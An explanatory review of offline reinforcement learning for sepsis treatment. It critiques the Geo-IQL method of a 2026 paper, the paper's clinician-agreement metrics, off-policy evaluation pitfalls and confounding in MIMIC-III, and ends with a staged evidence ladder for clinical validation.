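Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Intensive-care doctors treat it with fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and adjust the doses as the patient's condition changes. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) explains that the obvious test of a learned policy would be to treat many patients with it and average the outcomes. Researchers cannot do this with an unproven policy, so they rely on records such as MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care stays.

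*From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (Wanjari, 2026) trained a policy on these records with a distance-based penalty. The method, Geo-IQL, measures the average distance from each recorded state-action pair to its ten nearest neighbours in the dataset. The 30% of pairs with the smallest distances keep their full reward, and the others lose more reward the further they are from their neighbours. Standard IQL then trains on the adjusted rewards. Because Geo-IQL computes the penalties once in advance, it needs no ensemble.

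The distance is meant to represent epistemic uncertainty, but the penalty applies only to recorded pairs, so it lowers the value of rare records instead of directly penalising untried actions. The accompanying proof concerns a different penalty, which is subtracted from the finished Q-function in proportion to the distance from the dataset and is therefore zero for recorded pairs.

Wanjari compared the policies with the clinicians' recorded decisions:

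| Measure | IQL | Geo-IQL |
|---|---|---|
| agreement with clinicians, all steps | 68.7% | 64.2% |
| agreement with clinicians, final steps | 75.0% | 86.4% |
| learned value of the policy's action minus the clinician's | −0.017 | 0.014 |
| entropy of the policy | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| deviation from clinicians' vasopressor doses | 0.50 | 0.57 |

None of these measures estimates survival, although Wanjari interprets the results as actively improving on the clinicians within safe limits. Agreement with clinicians shows that a policy resembles current practice, including the treatment of patients who died, and low entropy shows only that the policy strongly favours particular actions.

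The positive value difference is also weak evidence, because it comes from the same critic that guided the policy. The penalty alone could produce this difference. If two treatments led to the same survival but the clinician chose the rarer one, the penalty would lower the value of the clinician's choice and make the policy look better.

Off-policy evaluation can be an unreliable test of the resulting policy. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) describes how a policy of never treating critical patients could receive a very high estimate. Clinicians almost always treat such patients, so importance sampling gives the records of those who died a weight near zero, and most of the negative rewards drop out of the estimate. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) cites a related danger in training. Common treatments for the sickest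 patients have consistently low rewards, while rare ones can have high but noisy value estimates, so Q-learning may recommend a dangerous treatment. A penalty on rare actions addresses this problem in training.

No uncertainty penalty corrects for missing information about why doctors chose a treatment. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) notes that decisions in MIMIC-III probably depended on facts absent from the database. If doctors gave a strong drug mainly to patients who looked sicker than their recorded measurements suggested, the drug would appear harmful. More records of the same kind would make this wrong conclusion look more certain, and every model in an ensemble could produce the same error.

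*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) treats retrospective results as an early stage of evidence. They can identify promising treatment patterns and rule out policies that the data barely support, but they cannot establish that a policy improves care. Later stages include running the policy silently alongside doctors, then offering them limited advice they can override, and finally conducting controlled trials. Even a policy with accurate value estimates needs these tests, because doctors may ignore its recommendations or change how they work in response.
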